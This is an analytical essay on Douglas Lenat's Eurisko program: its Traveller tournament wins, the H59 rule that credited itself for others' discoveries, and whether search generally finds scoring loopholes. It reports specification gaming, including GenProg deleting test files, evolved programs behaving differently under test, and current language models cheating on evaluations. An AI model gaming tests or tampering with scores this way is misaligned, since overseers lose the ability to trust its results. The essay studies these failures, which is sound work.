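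Another player posted a listing from a fan group's file. Its numbers and tonnages match Clark's summary of the printed page, except that the smallest ships are 100 tons in Clark's summary and 99 in the listing. In the listing, the main class of ship is named Eurisko. If the magazine used the same name, the program was visibly connected with the fleet in 1981, before Lenat published his account.

The players also gave some unintended support to Lenat's explanation of the designs. Kenneth Hagler could see why people had laughed at the ships and asked how they had won. He suspected that the many feeble weapons exploited a quirk in how the game assigned damage. Hans Rancke-Madsen thought the weapons served as armour, because the defender chose which system in a category a hit would destroy. Lenat had said much the same about the single laser on most of his ships. Neither player cites him on this,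 and both seem to have worked it out from the listing and the rules.

| Claim | Evidence apart from Lenat's word |
|---|---|
| The fleet won in 1981 | The publisher's magazine |
| It had 96 ships of six kinds | The same magazine, and players' copies of the listing |
| A second fleet won in 1982 | Retellings only, though the event was public |
| Eurisko designed the fleets | The name of the main class of ship |
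| Eurisko found particular loopholes | None |
| H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries | None |

The 1982 win probably happened, though the evidence is thin. Lenat claimed it in a leading journal within months, and the organisers and losing players could easily have contradicted him. But nobody at the tournament could have checked what Eurisko had done in his office.

The same is true of H59. Lenat writes that "we" examined and monitored the rule, but he doesn't say who else was there. Russ Greiner and Greg Harris, who helped him build the language in which he wrote Eurisko, could have seen H59. So could Ramano Rao, who used the program in the summer of 1981 for a project on inventing games.

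Some of the figures can be checked against each other. Lenat was still typing in units for the game a month before the tournament, and he ran the program overnight. Thirty 12-hour nights come to 360 hours on one machine. Johnson's 10,000 battles, at a minimum of two minutes each, would have taken at least 333 hours, so one machine could have run them all only if almost every battle was close to that minimum. At an average of eight minutes, they would have needed nearly four machines. Lenat says he used "one or more", so Johnson's total is possible, but it looks high unless several machines were running on most nights.

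### Sixty per cent Lenat

Lenat pruned and rewarded Eurisko's rules every morning during the Traveller runs. If he did one review for every 12 hours of machine time, his total of 1300 hours would have included about 108 reviews. If the average battle took eight minutes, he intervened roughly once every 90 battles on each machine.

Lenat put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" without saying how he arrived at the figure. Yet he wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, by which he meant the loopholes, and recognised the importance of most of them. He described his own contribution as recognising the importance of the rest and catching mistakes.

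These statements are compatible if most of the credit is for selection. A dog breeder largely determines a breed over many generations by choosing which dogs reproduce, even though he doesn't create the variation between puppies. Lenat influenced which fleets the program tried the following night by deleting some rules and rewarding others. So he helped steer the program towards its later designs, even if every new design first appeared in Eurisko's output.

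It isn't certain that every design originated with Eurisko. Lenat's account doesn't make clear, for example, whether the idea of using warships as fuel tenders was his or the program's. He published no log showing who proposed each design, who saw its value and who decided to keep it.

The morning reviews also complicate Lenat's view that Eurisko did well partly because it lacked common sense, because he was filtering its rules every day and favouring the ones that made sense to him. His filtering may have done little harm because he was not an experienced player with firm ideas about tactics. He told Johnson he had never played Traveller by hand before the tournament and had only talked to people about it. An experienced player might well have deleted the rule that recommended smaller ships.

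Lenat believed that Eurisko would eventually have corrected the mistakes he caught, after wasting "inordinate amounts of time". If he was right, his corrections mainly made the search faster. But the tournament had a fixed date, so a slower search might have produced a worse fleet by then.

Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that Eurisko relied on its user as an evaluator, and Ren and colleagues repeat the criticism. It is partly right for the wargame. Simulated battles determined which of two fleets was better without Lenat's help, and Eurisko tested its candidate rules against the results. Lenat's judgement mattered more for the rules, because he could delete one regardless of its record in battle. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the claim that Eurisko learned good heuristics than to its ability to compare fleets.

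People had a large role in Eurisko's mathematical work as well. After about 500 hours, it had considered another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later inspected these and agreed. Lenat tidied up most of the number theory by hand. In one case he replaced a valid but slow method of factoring numbers with a faster one.

His claim that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone combines two predictions, and he tested neither. There is some evidence that he could not have won alone. The fleet he gave Eurisko to start with had 20 large ships, much like the fleets that lost, so he probably would not have designed the winning fleet unaided. He could have tested the prediction about Eurisko by running it for the same number of hours without the morning reviews, but he reports no such run.

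### Whether a simulator would have been enough

A person with an ordinary simulator might have done as well as Eurisko. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the victory may be better evidence about TCS than about Eurisko. If fleet design decides most battles, almost any program that simulates enough of them may find a strong fleet.

One commenter in that thread goes further and says that Lenat won the tournament, with Eurisko doing calculations that would have been tedious by hand. He thinks even 40 per cent is probably too much credit for the program, given that Lenat was promoting it. Another compares the case to the board game *Risk*, saying that once people could play it quickly on a computer, they could easily see that holding Australia early was a huge advantage.

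Lenat's motive to exaggerate the program's achievement is a good reason for caution, but it casts more doubt on some of his claims than on others. He would be unlikely to say that he deserved most of the credit if he were trying to exaggerate what Eurisko did. The claim that Eurisko produced *all* the innovative designs is more useful as promotion, and the passage about the fuel tenders suggests that it is too strong.

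The *Risk* comparison also leaves out a large part of what Lenat says Eurisko did. In *Risk*, people watched the games and drew the lesson. By his account, Eurisko itself wrote rules to explain each result, tested them against earlier battles and designed new fleets to choose between the rules. If that is accurate, the program did more than bookkeeping, but it is unclear whether the extra work produced a better fleet than simple trial and error would have.

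The thread's author proposed looking for a winning fleet with standard machine learning and genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the best of earlier ones. Success would make Eurisko's special abilities look unnecessary, while failure would be some evidence that Lenat had built something unusual. The author asked whether anyone had already tried this, but nobody in the thread reported an attempt.

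Success was hard to recognise without the other entrants' fleets. The author suggested checking whether the new program's fleet resembled Eurisko's, and the thread includes the 1981 listing. But resemblance is a poor test, because a better fleet might look very different. A player in collins355's thread thinks only meson guns can kill Eurisko's main ships, which suggests how to design a fleet against them. In the 1995 discussion, Derek Wildstar also thought a clever player, or someone with plenty of computer time, could have prepared a counterfleet.

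A fairer experiment would give several methods the same simulator, starting fleet and number of hours. The first method could make random changes and keep the winner of each battle. The second could add Eurisko's method of writing and testing rules, and the third could have a person design the fleet by studying the simulated results. The resulting fleets could fight one another, the 1981 winner and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. This would show how much the rules contributed, as long as nobody pruned them during the experiment.

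The closest thing to this in Lenat's paper is an experiment on simulated animals. Eurisko mutated the animals, made them compete and bred from the fittest. It also detected which changes tended to occur together in improved animals, and then made those pairs more likely. For example, animals that were worse at defending themselves did better if they were also more sensitive to nearby predators.

Lenat reports that evolution made almost no progress with random mutation but progressed quite rapidly with these heuristic rules. This supports his view that heuristics could add something to simulation, but he gives no figures for the comparison. The experiment also cannot show how much heuristics helped in TCS, where the best designs may have been easier to find.

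### Armour and mobility in the retellings

Later descriptions of the 1981 fleet contradict one another on two basic points:

| Account | Armour | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Published listing | Heavy on the 75 main ships | Main ships have agility 2; seven small ships have agility 6 |
| Lenat (1983) | Heavy | Mostly slow, with one tiny and very agile ship |
| Johnson (1984) | Heavy | Mostly slow and clumsy, with one tiny and very agile ship |
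| Malcolm Gladwell in *The New Yorker* (2009) | None | None |
| The online list of gaming examples | Defenceless | Stationary |

The listing is the best guide because the publisher printed it in the year of the tournament. It supports the two early accounts on armour and on how slow most of the ships were. The accounts are less reliable on details, such as the number of small, agile ships.

The ships cannot have been completely immobile, because the tournament rules quoted in collins355's thread required every ship and small craft to be able to accelerate at 1 g, roughly the acceleration of a falling object on Earth.

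Gladwell's version may combine the two tournaments, taking the lack of speed from the 1981 fleet and the lack of armour from the 1982 fleet to describe a fleet that never existed. Gladwell was quoting Lenat, who was recalling events from 28 years earlier, so any mix-up may have begun with Lenat. Lenat's 1983 paper is better evidence than his later memories.

Some summaries also misdescribe the second fleet, saying that Eurisko won in 1982 with much the same strategy after discovering that it could destroy its own damaged ships. Lenat described different ships and a different approach to defence, and the self-sinking ship was only one detail. K. Eric Drexler also calls the second fleet "very different" in his book *Engines of Creation*, which Nick Munn quotes in the 1995 discussion.

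Memories of the first fleet were becoming unreliable by 1995. One player recalled a magazine article saying that all its ships were identical, and Clark corrected him from the printed page. Two others believed that the publisher's magazine had never printed the winning fleet.

These differences affect what the fleet appears to show. A crowd of defenceless, motionless ships sounds like an absurd trick that could work only under broken rules, while a large number of heavily armoured missile ships sounds more like an ordinary strategy.

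### The threat to end the tournaments

The story that the organisers threatened to cancel the contest comes from Lenat's interview with Johnson. Drexler repeats it and says Lenat "bowed out". A commenter in the replication thread turns it into a ban for violating the spirit of the game, but Lenat described a request and a conditional threat. He said the organisers "basically asked us not to compete again", and the word "basically" suggests he was paraphrasing.

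In his 1983 paper, however, Lenat was still planning to enter the 1983 tournament. The journal received the paper in August 1982, a month after the second tournament, and a revised version in October.

Lenat's plan to compete doesn't contradict the organisers' threat if they made the threat after October. If they made it straight after the second win, it is odd that he left the plan in the revised paper. He may have hoped they would relent, or he may not have updated the passage. Drexler dates the threat to 1983, which would resolve the problem, but he doesn't say how he knew.

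No statement from the organisers confirms or denies the story. They were plausibly annoyed, since they had already rewritten their rules after his first win. The exact threat is less certain because it rests on one participant's recollection in 1984.

The organisers had said they would end the contest only if Lenat entered and won again, and he stayed away. One player in the 1995 discussion thought this threat explained why the tournaments had stopped so soon, but if they did end early, there must have been another reason.

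### A dispute about how Lenat described his programs

The first detailed criticism of Lenat's reporting concerned AM, Eurisko's predecessor. In 1984, Ritchie and Hanna used AM as a case study in AI research methods. They argued that researchers often built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which made it hard for others to build on the work. They found AM's techniques obscure, though its results were striking.

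Their complaint would stand even if AM's discoveries were real. A program might produce the idea of a prime number while readers remain unsure which general method led to it. The discovery is less impressive if it came from a rule the programmer wrote that fits it especially closely than if it came from rules that work in many fields. Readers need to see the actual rules to know which kind produced it.

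*Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* defends Lenat to some extent, saying that his critics misunderstood AM because he described it in informal pseudocode, which resembles a program but leaves out details that a computer would need. The defence may be correct, but it partly concedes the critics' point. If informed readers could not tell from the description how AM worked, the description was not clear enough to support all the conclusions Lenat drew from it.

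In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox PARC, gave their own account of AM's success. They asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts AM discovered, and emphasised how the program represented them. Their explanation depends on the close match between mathematics and Lisp, and credits AM's heuristics less than Lenat originally had. Lenat and his critics disagreed less on this question than the dispute suggests.

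Eurisko's documentation is better than AM's in some ways. The 1983 paper prints several units with their slots and values, and it reports failures, such as the lack of any powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat also admits that one of his arguments is circular. He based his criteria for suitable subjects on his experience with AM and Eurisko, then used them to explain how well the two programs had done. He says only future work can test the criteria.

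But the paper does not contain enough detail for anyone to rebuild the program or reproduce H59. For that, other researchers needed the code.

Stanford's archives also hold a three-page assessment from May 1983, catalogued as *Revuew [sic] of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project*. Barbara Hayes-Roth wrote it, with contributions from Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum. It comes from a folder of reviews of Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project, which Lenat thanked in his paper for its computing facilities. The reviewers were therefore his colleagues, but they were experts who could have questioned him while the work was still going on. Neither Johnson nor the later retellings use the assessment.

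### The files found in 2023

For decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could examine Eurisko's code. AM had been available to other people at Stanford, but Lenat kept the Eurisko source to himself, and he later said he had no copy of either program. The programmer White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how outsiders gained access to the code in November 2023, after Lenat's death.

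The search began with Lenat's doctoral thesis. In it he listed AM's four files and where they were stored, joking that anyone who wanted to "steal AM" should take them all. The name AM is too short to search for, so White_Flame searched for the file names. They led to SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The contents of Lenat's account, which had been password-protected until he died, were there and included AM, Eurisko and some files about Traveller.

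White_Flame thought the Eurisko code might be complete and published both programs. Another programmer, who uses the name seveno4, got Eurisko running in 2024 with almost no changes. It runs in Medley Interlisp, a modern version of the system Lenat wrote it for. The public copy comes with instructions for compiling and starting Eurisko, and a setting from 0 to 100 controls how much the program reports as it runs.

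This confirms that Eurisko was a real program, and other people can now run it and read its rules. Neither White_Flame's account nor the instructions give a date for this version, so it may not be the one behind the stories from 1981 and 1982.

Logs among Lenat's Stanford files show Eurisko running in March 1981, a few months before the first tournament. In the first 89 tasks of one run, the highest-numbered heuristic that appears is H19, far below H59. Lenat may have added many more before July, and a heuristic could have existed without appearing in those tasks. Still, the logs show an earlier stage of the program than the one he described in 1983.

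The recovered files came from a Stanford computer, but the work on the fleets probably took place elsewhere, since Lenat ran the battles on Xerox 1100 machines. According to a colleague from the early days of Cyc, Lenat had worked for three years in a single saved memory image on the Xerox machine in his office, updating it as he went instead of keeping everything in separate source files. The colleague doubts that any copy of the image survives. If that is right, the final state of the Traveller program may be lost, even though some related files exist at Stanford.

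The March logs make the story of H59 more believable. When the heuristic H1 added a task to the agenda, it also wrote a "CreditTo" entry containing its own name. So a rule normally named itself as a contributor, and the name was in an action slot that Eurisko could edit.

Some edits in the logs show how Eurisko could misassign credit. It made a new version of H1 by changing one term in one of its actions, but the new version's "CreditTo" entry still named H1, so any credit for the new version's tasks would have gone to H1. In the next task, Eurisko made another version of H1, in which the formula for a new conjecture's worth used the Worth of the first new version instead of H1's own.

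These changes show that random edits could redirect credit and change whose score counted. The changes were not cheating, and neither rule was H59, but a similar edit to a different rule could have produced something like it. The logs don't show how "CreditTo" entries affected Worth, so that part of the mechanism still depends on Lenat's account.

Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports finding H59, the protected layer or the code that designed the fleets. White_Flame found the Traveller files hard to separate from the rest and in January 2024 published a rough grouping of the contents of Lenat's account. Failing to find H59 would not show that Lenat invented it, because it may have existed only in the lost memory image.

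Researchers could still use the working program to test whether the story is plausible. They could run it many times with different random choices and look for rules that gain Worth without creating anything useful. They could then rerun the program with each of those rules removed in turn.

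## Is finding loopholes a general property of search?

Eurisko had no neural network and fitted no statistical model to data, yet one of its rules collected credit it had not earned, and its fleets won by exploiting a rulebook. The cause may lie in search itself, meaning any process that generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to try next. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

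1. A search prefers whatever scores well.
2. For some candidates, the score departs from what the people who set it intended.
3. The search can reach some of those candidates, and they outscore the honest solutions it finds.
4. Nothing removes them before the search settles on a winner.

A search that meets all four conditions will end up with a loophole. None of the conditions involves neural networks, statistics or training data.

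A search favors high scores almost by definition. The score usually differs from what was intended when it stands in for something else, as a simulated battle stands in for a real one. There is no such gap when the score is the whole aim, as checkmate is in chess. Most of the doubt is about what a search can reach and what happens to loopholes after it finds them.

### Who draws this lesson from Eurisko

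Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, introduced many later readers to Eurisko, but he used it to discuss self-improvement. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he asks why a program that could rewrite its own rules didn't keep improving indefinitely. He answers that it "ran out of steam" because each improvement led to too few others. He compares it to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, the time saved might let a second pass bring the total to 24 per cent and a third to 24.8, but the total would never exceed 25. Yudkowsky counts the Traveller victory as an achievement, wrongly calling the American title a world championship, and doesn't mention loopholes or H59.

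He writes that Eurisko's changes to itself were "either evolutionarily blind, or produced by the simple procedural rules" of some heuristic. If such a weak search could find loopholes, finding them doesn't take much intelligence.

The general argument appears more directly in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the AI articles. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, the best options under a flawed score are likely to be "strange, weird, and extreme" by the standards of the people who wrote the score. Those people may not foresee the problem, because people looking for good options tend to consider only normal ones. Lenat had said much the same about the other tournament entrants, whose ideas of real warfare kept them to conventional fleets.

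"Extreme" needs some qualification in the case of TCS. Eurisko's own rule recommended designs that were only nearly extreme, and the Cisor's weight was extreme only in that it fell just under the limit the rules set for its size class.

Lenat came close to drawing the general lesson in his advice on choosing a field. He thought automated discovery worked best in a large, little-explored space that did not necessarily match everyday intuition. Those conditions also favour loopholes, because where intuition is a poor guide, a program is more likely to find something new and the people who write its scoring rule are less likely to foresee what it will reward.

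### How much searching it takes

Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 is a loophole that outscores every honest solution. Each try has a 0.9999 probability of missing it, so the chance that *n* independent tries find at least one is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The middle column of the table gives this chance. The last column shows the results for a weaker loophole, which is just as common but outscores only 99.9 per cent of honest candidates.

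| Tries | Chance that the winner is a loophole, if it beats every honest solution | Chance if it beats 99.9 per cent of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | under 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 99% | practically zero |

More searching makes the strong loophole almost certain to win, but it helps the weak one only for about the first 1,000 tries. After that, the search is increasingly likely to have found an honest solution that scores higher than the weak loophole. The argument therefore depends on loopholes outscoring honest solutions, as well as on a search being able to reach them.

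The calculation assumes that each try is independent and that loopholes are equally common throughout the search. It also assumes that the score contains no random error, that the search keeps the best candidate it has seen, and that nobody intervenes.

The middle column also suggests why loopholes surprise people. The troublesome ones are too rare to turn up in the designer's tests but common enough to turn up in the search. A designer who checks 100 candidates by hand has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no loophole, while a program that then tries 50,000 has a 99 per cent chance of finding one. If loopholes made up one candidate in five, the designer would notice almost at once and change the score. If they made up one in a billion, the program would probably never find any.

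Lenat described a similar range for useful discoveries. In his work on microchips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. He thought a rate of one in a billion would have made the task unsuitable for automation in the 1980s, while a rate of one in five would have made an AI program unnecessary. At one in 500, independent sampling would have an even chance of finding an interesting device after about 350 candidates and a 99 per cent chance after about 2,300.

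Johnson reports 10,000 battles, which would put Eurisko's first tournament search in the third row of the table, but its tries were not independent. Eurisko made most fleets by modifying earlier ones, guided by rules drawn from past battles. Such guidance can make a loophole much easier to find, or it can make no difference.

A loophole might require four settings to be right, each with ten possible values. A random design would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. If each correct setting raises the score separately, a search that changes one setting at a time needs at most 36 changes to get all four right. If only the complete combination raises the score, the score can't guide the search, which then needs about 10,000 random tries on average.

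The crew trick falls between these cases. For a ship that needs 99 people, a crew of 100 is no better than a crew of 99, but a crew of 101 makes the first hit harmless. A search that added one person at a time and kept only improvements would therefore stop at 99, while one that sometimes added two would find the loophole immediately. Lenat doesn't record which changes Eurisko tried.

### What a search can express

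A search cannot find a candidate it never generates, however long it runs. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz on the US Navy's war games before the Second World War. Nimitz said the players had rehearsed the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Presumably they would not have foreseen those attacks by playing more games of the same kind.

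The candidates a search generates depend on its language (the terms in which it writes them) and its operators (the changes it can make to them). Lenat learned how much this matters when he tried to apply AM's methods to heuristics.

AM defined each mathematical concept with a short piece of Lisp. Its test for a set of sets was two lines that checked whether a thing was a set and whether every member was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lenat came to see AM as exploring small Lisp programs rather than mathematics. AM did well because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to a useful definition often gave another useful one. Its success rate fell as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

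The heuristics were much longer. Each had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and many of these blocks ran to more than a page. Changing them almost always produced useless rules, and often harmful ones, because a random change to a long program usually breaks it.

To fix this, Lenat looked for things that many rules had in common and gave each its own slot. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing there. After six years of such changes, the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Each slot also held a known kind of code, so a change to that code was more likely to make sense. The operators that had failed before began to produce what Lenat called "a high percentage of 'winners'".

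Lenat gives no figure for that percentage. In his most detailed count, from the improved rerun of the H13 experiment, only two of the 39 variants were potentially better than the original. He also changed many other things over those six years. But there is little reason to doubt the direction of the effect, since the finding was awkward for him. It meant that AM's success had owed a good deal to Lisp, and he wrote that it looked "much more like a fluke".

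The chance that a random search finds a loophole can depend heavily on the language it uses. Suppose a language has 20 symbols, and a loophole takes three symbols to write. A random three-symbol expression has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being the loophole, so 10,000 tries have a 71 per cent chance of finding it. If the same loophole takes ten symbols in another 20-symbol language, there are about 10 trillion expressions of that length, and 10,000 tries have roughly a one in a billion chance of finding it.

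This probably helps explain H59. In Eurisko's recovered logs, the instruction that credits a rule is a short, separate entry, which the program could copy or change without disturbing the rest of the rule. In the old format, the same instruction would have been part of a page of Lisp, where a random edit would have been far more likely to break the rule than to redirect the credit. Lenat doesn't make this connection, but if it is right, the language that let Eurisko write useful rules also made the parasitic one easier to produce.

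A better language does not necessarily make every loophole easier to find. Terms that shorten the intended solutions may not shorten the loopholes, and a designer can leave some actions out of the language. For example, a chess program that searches only legal moves cannot find a way to win by tampering with its opponent's clock.

The linear programming that led the TCS designers to recommend about 20 huge ships was a search that missed the loopholes. An ordinary linear program can't represent sudden jumps, such as a rule under which 99 and 100 people are equally vulnerable and 101 are much safer. Eurisko searched the same game, with the same budget and the same flaws in its rules, but it worked with the rules themselves, while the linear program worked with a smoothed version that lacked at least some of the flaws.

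Cao and Yang judge new concepts with a measure that counts a solution's length as infinite if the search can't discover it within its budget. They apply the measure to ordinary tasks, but it works just as well for loopholes. A loophole matters to a particular search only if its length is finite on this measure, and adding a new term to the language can make it finite. Cao and Yang cite DreamCoder, a program that solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions, and uses those functions on later tasks. Lenat did something similar with slots, though DreamCoder works within a formal language and with an evaluator that people supply.

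### Programs whose rules could not touch their scores

AM, BACON and HR all searched for discoveries, and none had rules that could rewrite the scoring. If search alone were enough to find loopholes, these programs should have exploited their scores too.

AM had a score that could mislead it. Its heuristics suggest new concepts and estimate how interesting each one is (Lenat, 1976). One rule is to look for a weaker version of any test that at least ten times as many things fail as pass. This worked well for equality between sets, where it led AM towards the concept of number. By the same rule, a test for numbers that are both odd and even would deserve more work, because everything fails it. AM did define that class, and Lenat counted it among the program's useless results.

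The score no longer measured what it was meant to, but it is hard to call this gaming. The useless concepts wasted AM's time, but Lenat doesn't report that they earned exceptional scores and crowded out good ones. He complained that the program had run out of suitable heuristics. AM also withstood several "de-tuning" experiments, performing about as well with rough scores as with careful ones, so a false score would have had less influence on it.

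BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of measurements. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. It stopped when it found a combination that stayed constant. It rediscovered Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. Scoring by constancy alone would leave a loophole, because any quantity divided by itself is constant. But a designer can easily foresee and exclude that loophole, and BACON's few operations left little room for others.

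Simon Colton's later program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, applies a fixed set of operations to tables of examples. To define the prime numbers, it starts with a table of divisors, counts how many each number has, and keeps the numbers with exactly two. It then compares the new table with its existing ones and proposes a conjecture if one table matches or contains another.

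In *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation*, Llano, Ireland and Pease (2011) used HR to look for properties that would help prove software designs correct. On a model of electronic purses that transfer money to one another, HR produced 4,545 conjectures in 1,000 steps. Across their experiments, each run produced between 3,000 and 12,000 conjectures, of which very few were interesting.

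HR's tables could also support false conjectures. For example, a table that stopped at 8 would suggest that every odd number above 1 is prime, but 9 is not. In mathematics, HR also tries to prove or disprove its conjectures. Llano and colleagues added a filter that used failed proofs to decide which concepts HR should concentrate on and which conjectures to keep. HR's dull conjectures were a nuisance, but they had not ranked above better ones by exploiting a score.

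None of this resembles H59, which could exist only because Eurisko's rules could edit the records behind their scores. The comparison shows that tampering depends on access to the scoring process, but it is fairly weak evidence against the argument that search in general finds loopholes. AM's longest run took an hour, while Eurisko spent about 500 hours on mathematics and 1,300 on Traveller, so we can't tell whether any of these programs would have found subtler loopholes in a much longer search. Some loopholes may also have gone unreported, since a programmer who noticed BACON dividing a quantity by itself would probably have fixed the fault without reporting it.

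### What happens to a loophole once it appears

People remove many loopholes as soon as they see them. Lenat pruned Eurisko's rules every morning during the Traveller runs and could have deleted any that depended on an unrealistic trick, but he kept such rules because he wanted to win. A naval architect would have deleted many of them, so whether loopholes survive can depend on who reviews the output and what they want.

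Removing the known loopholes may not be enough. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, if a designer bans one perverse solution, the best remaining option is likely to be perverse too. In 1982, for example, the TCS directors closed most of the previous year's loopholes, but the new rules allowed different combinations to exploit, and Eurisko won again.

Even a careful reviewer must find every loophole that beats the honest solutions. If a rulebook has five such loopholes and the reviewer has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each one, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one survives.

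A second test can also be exploited. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who works on digital evolution, wanted to stop mutations from making his self-copying programs reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the programs in the main population began to speed up again. The variants that had spread did not copy themselves when given the test's inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to match the main environment's. The next successful variants used their speed-increasing behaviour only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test.

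Ofria's programs had no neural networks and no access to the code that tested them. His test removed programs that showed the unwanted behaviour during the test and left those that happened to behave differently in the main population, so the population adapted to the test as well.

### Whether Eurisko adds anything to the evidence from evolution

Ofria's case comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In another case, Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk or crawl, so he rewarded them for their speed over the ground. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over.

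Eurisko and digital evolution are only partly independent pieces of evidence, because Eurisko also worked by varying candidates and selecting among them. Its fleet search mutated designs, made them fight and kept the winners, and Lenat called it a "heuristically-guided evolution process". H59 also came from a system that altered rules and favoured the ones with high scores. Eurisko's written rules made its search less random than Sims's, but not fundamentally different in kind.

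Showing that the problem is wider than evolution would require a search that does not breed new candidates from successful ones. Research on automatic program repair provides one, although GenProg, a repair tool developed by Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, is itself evolutionary. GenProg takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It deletes statements or copies in others from elsewhere in the program, then breeds from the versions that pass the most tests.

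Two of GenProg's results have become standard examples of gaming. In one, the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the other, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and because of the way the test code handled missing files, that version and all its competitors got perfect scores. Unlike the empty list, the deletion destroyed records that the scoring depended on, much as H59 corrupted the list of discoverers, although H59 credited only itself.

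Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) then checked GenProg's repairs more systematically. Its developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but errors in the testing set-up had let through many fixes that should have failed. When the researchers ran the tests properly, only 18 bugs had a reported fix that passed, and they judged only two of those bugs to be correctly fixed. Most of the other fixes amounted to deleting part of the program, sometimes including features that people needed.

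The same researchers built a tool called Kali that could do little except remove functionality. It tried the possible deletions in order, without mutation, breeding or learning. Kali produced at least as many repairs that passed the tests as GenProg did, and at least as many correct ones. Most of Kali's passing repairs were wrong, so a systematic search also exploited weak tests. This is better evidence for the general argument than Eurisko, because Kali has neither a neural network nor an evolving population.

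### Stories chosen because they are surprising

People remember and retell stories of searches that do something odd, but rarely write about a search that produces an acceptable design and stops. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, some of which had nothing to do with loopholes, so their collection can't show how often searches find loopholes. For example, 50 clear cases of gaming would mean half of all projects were affected if they came from 100 projects, but only one in 200 if they came from 10,000.

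Eurisko's fame has a similar cause. Lenat reports using the program in eight fields: fleet design, elementary mathematics, Lisp programming, simulated evolution, games in general, microchips, heuristics and the invention of new slots. Something like a loophole appears in his account of three of them: the fleets, the faster but sometimes faulty Lisp code, and H59. Later writers seldom mention its work in mathematics, where Eurisko spent about half its time rediscovering AM's results and defining useful new objects and operations, another quarter on awful concepts, and the rest on largely unsuccessful attempts to write new heuristics and slots.

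The rate of three out of eight is also unreliable, because Lenat covers several of the fields in a few paragraphs and may have left out faults that were less interesting to report. But the count shows that one program, with much the same general heuristics, exploited flaws in some fields and not noticeably in others.

The repair study examined GenProg's reported results for a fixed set of bugs, including the unremarkable ones, so it can show how common failures were. Most of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong, though some may simply have been poor work that the tests missed, rather than clear hacks. The people who wrote the tests meant them to help find mistakes, and assumed that whoever changed the program was trying to fix it.

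### Possible, common or inevitable

Calling loophole-finding "generic" can mean three things. The first is that a search can find loopholes without neural networks or statistical learning. H59 is enough to establish this if Lenat's account is accurate, and either GenProg or Sims's falling towers would establish it without relying on his account.

Whether such searches commonly find loopholes depends on the task. The repair tools often passed weak tests with bad repairs. HR and BACON had narrow operations and outputs that people could check, and their known problems were not loopholes. No study has measured how often this happens across a representative sample of searches, and it isn't obvious what such a sample would contain.

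Search in general favours high scores, but whether this leads to a loophole depends on the particular score, language and safeguards. The strongest claim is that any search will find a loophole if it runs for long enough. Under the sampling formula, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the number of tries grows, but only if loopholes exist, the search can express them and they beat every honest solution. The linear program for TCS, for example, could have run for a century without finding the crew trick. The argument can also fail if a designer has repaired the rules, or if a second check is really independent of the score.

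### What learned systems add

Current AI systems based on neural networks exploit their tests often enough to make their abilities harder to measure. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR called neither figure robust. How METR counted cheating changed the estimate by a factor of about 24, more than most real improvements between models would.

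These systems fit the same four premises but differ from Eurisko in what they can reach. Eurisko found exploits by changing small pieces of code whose wider effects it did not represent. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about software, including how test scripts work and how people have bypassed them, so it may propose an exploit in its first few attempts. If training raises the share of exploits among its candidates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the chance that ten independent tries include one rises from 0.1 per cent to 65 per cent. Many of these systems can also run commands and edit files, so they can take actions that nobody listed in advance.

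When training rewards a neural network for an exploit, it adjusts weights that the network also uses for other work, so similar behaviour may appear in tasks where nobody rewarded it. H59's trick raised the score of a single rule, and deleting that rule would have ended it, but a neural network has no single unit to delete. Lenat had to watch H59 run before he understood its score, but he could then read the instruction responsible. A neural network's weights are harder to read, although the reasoning that some models write out can reveal an exploit.

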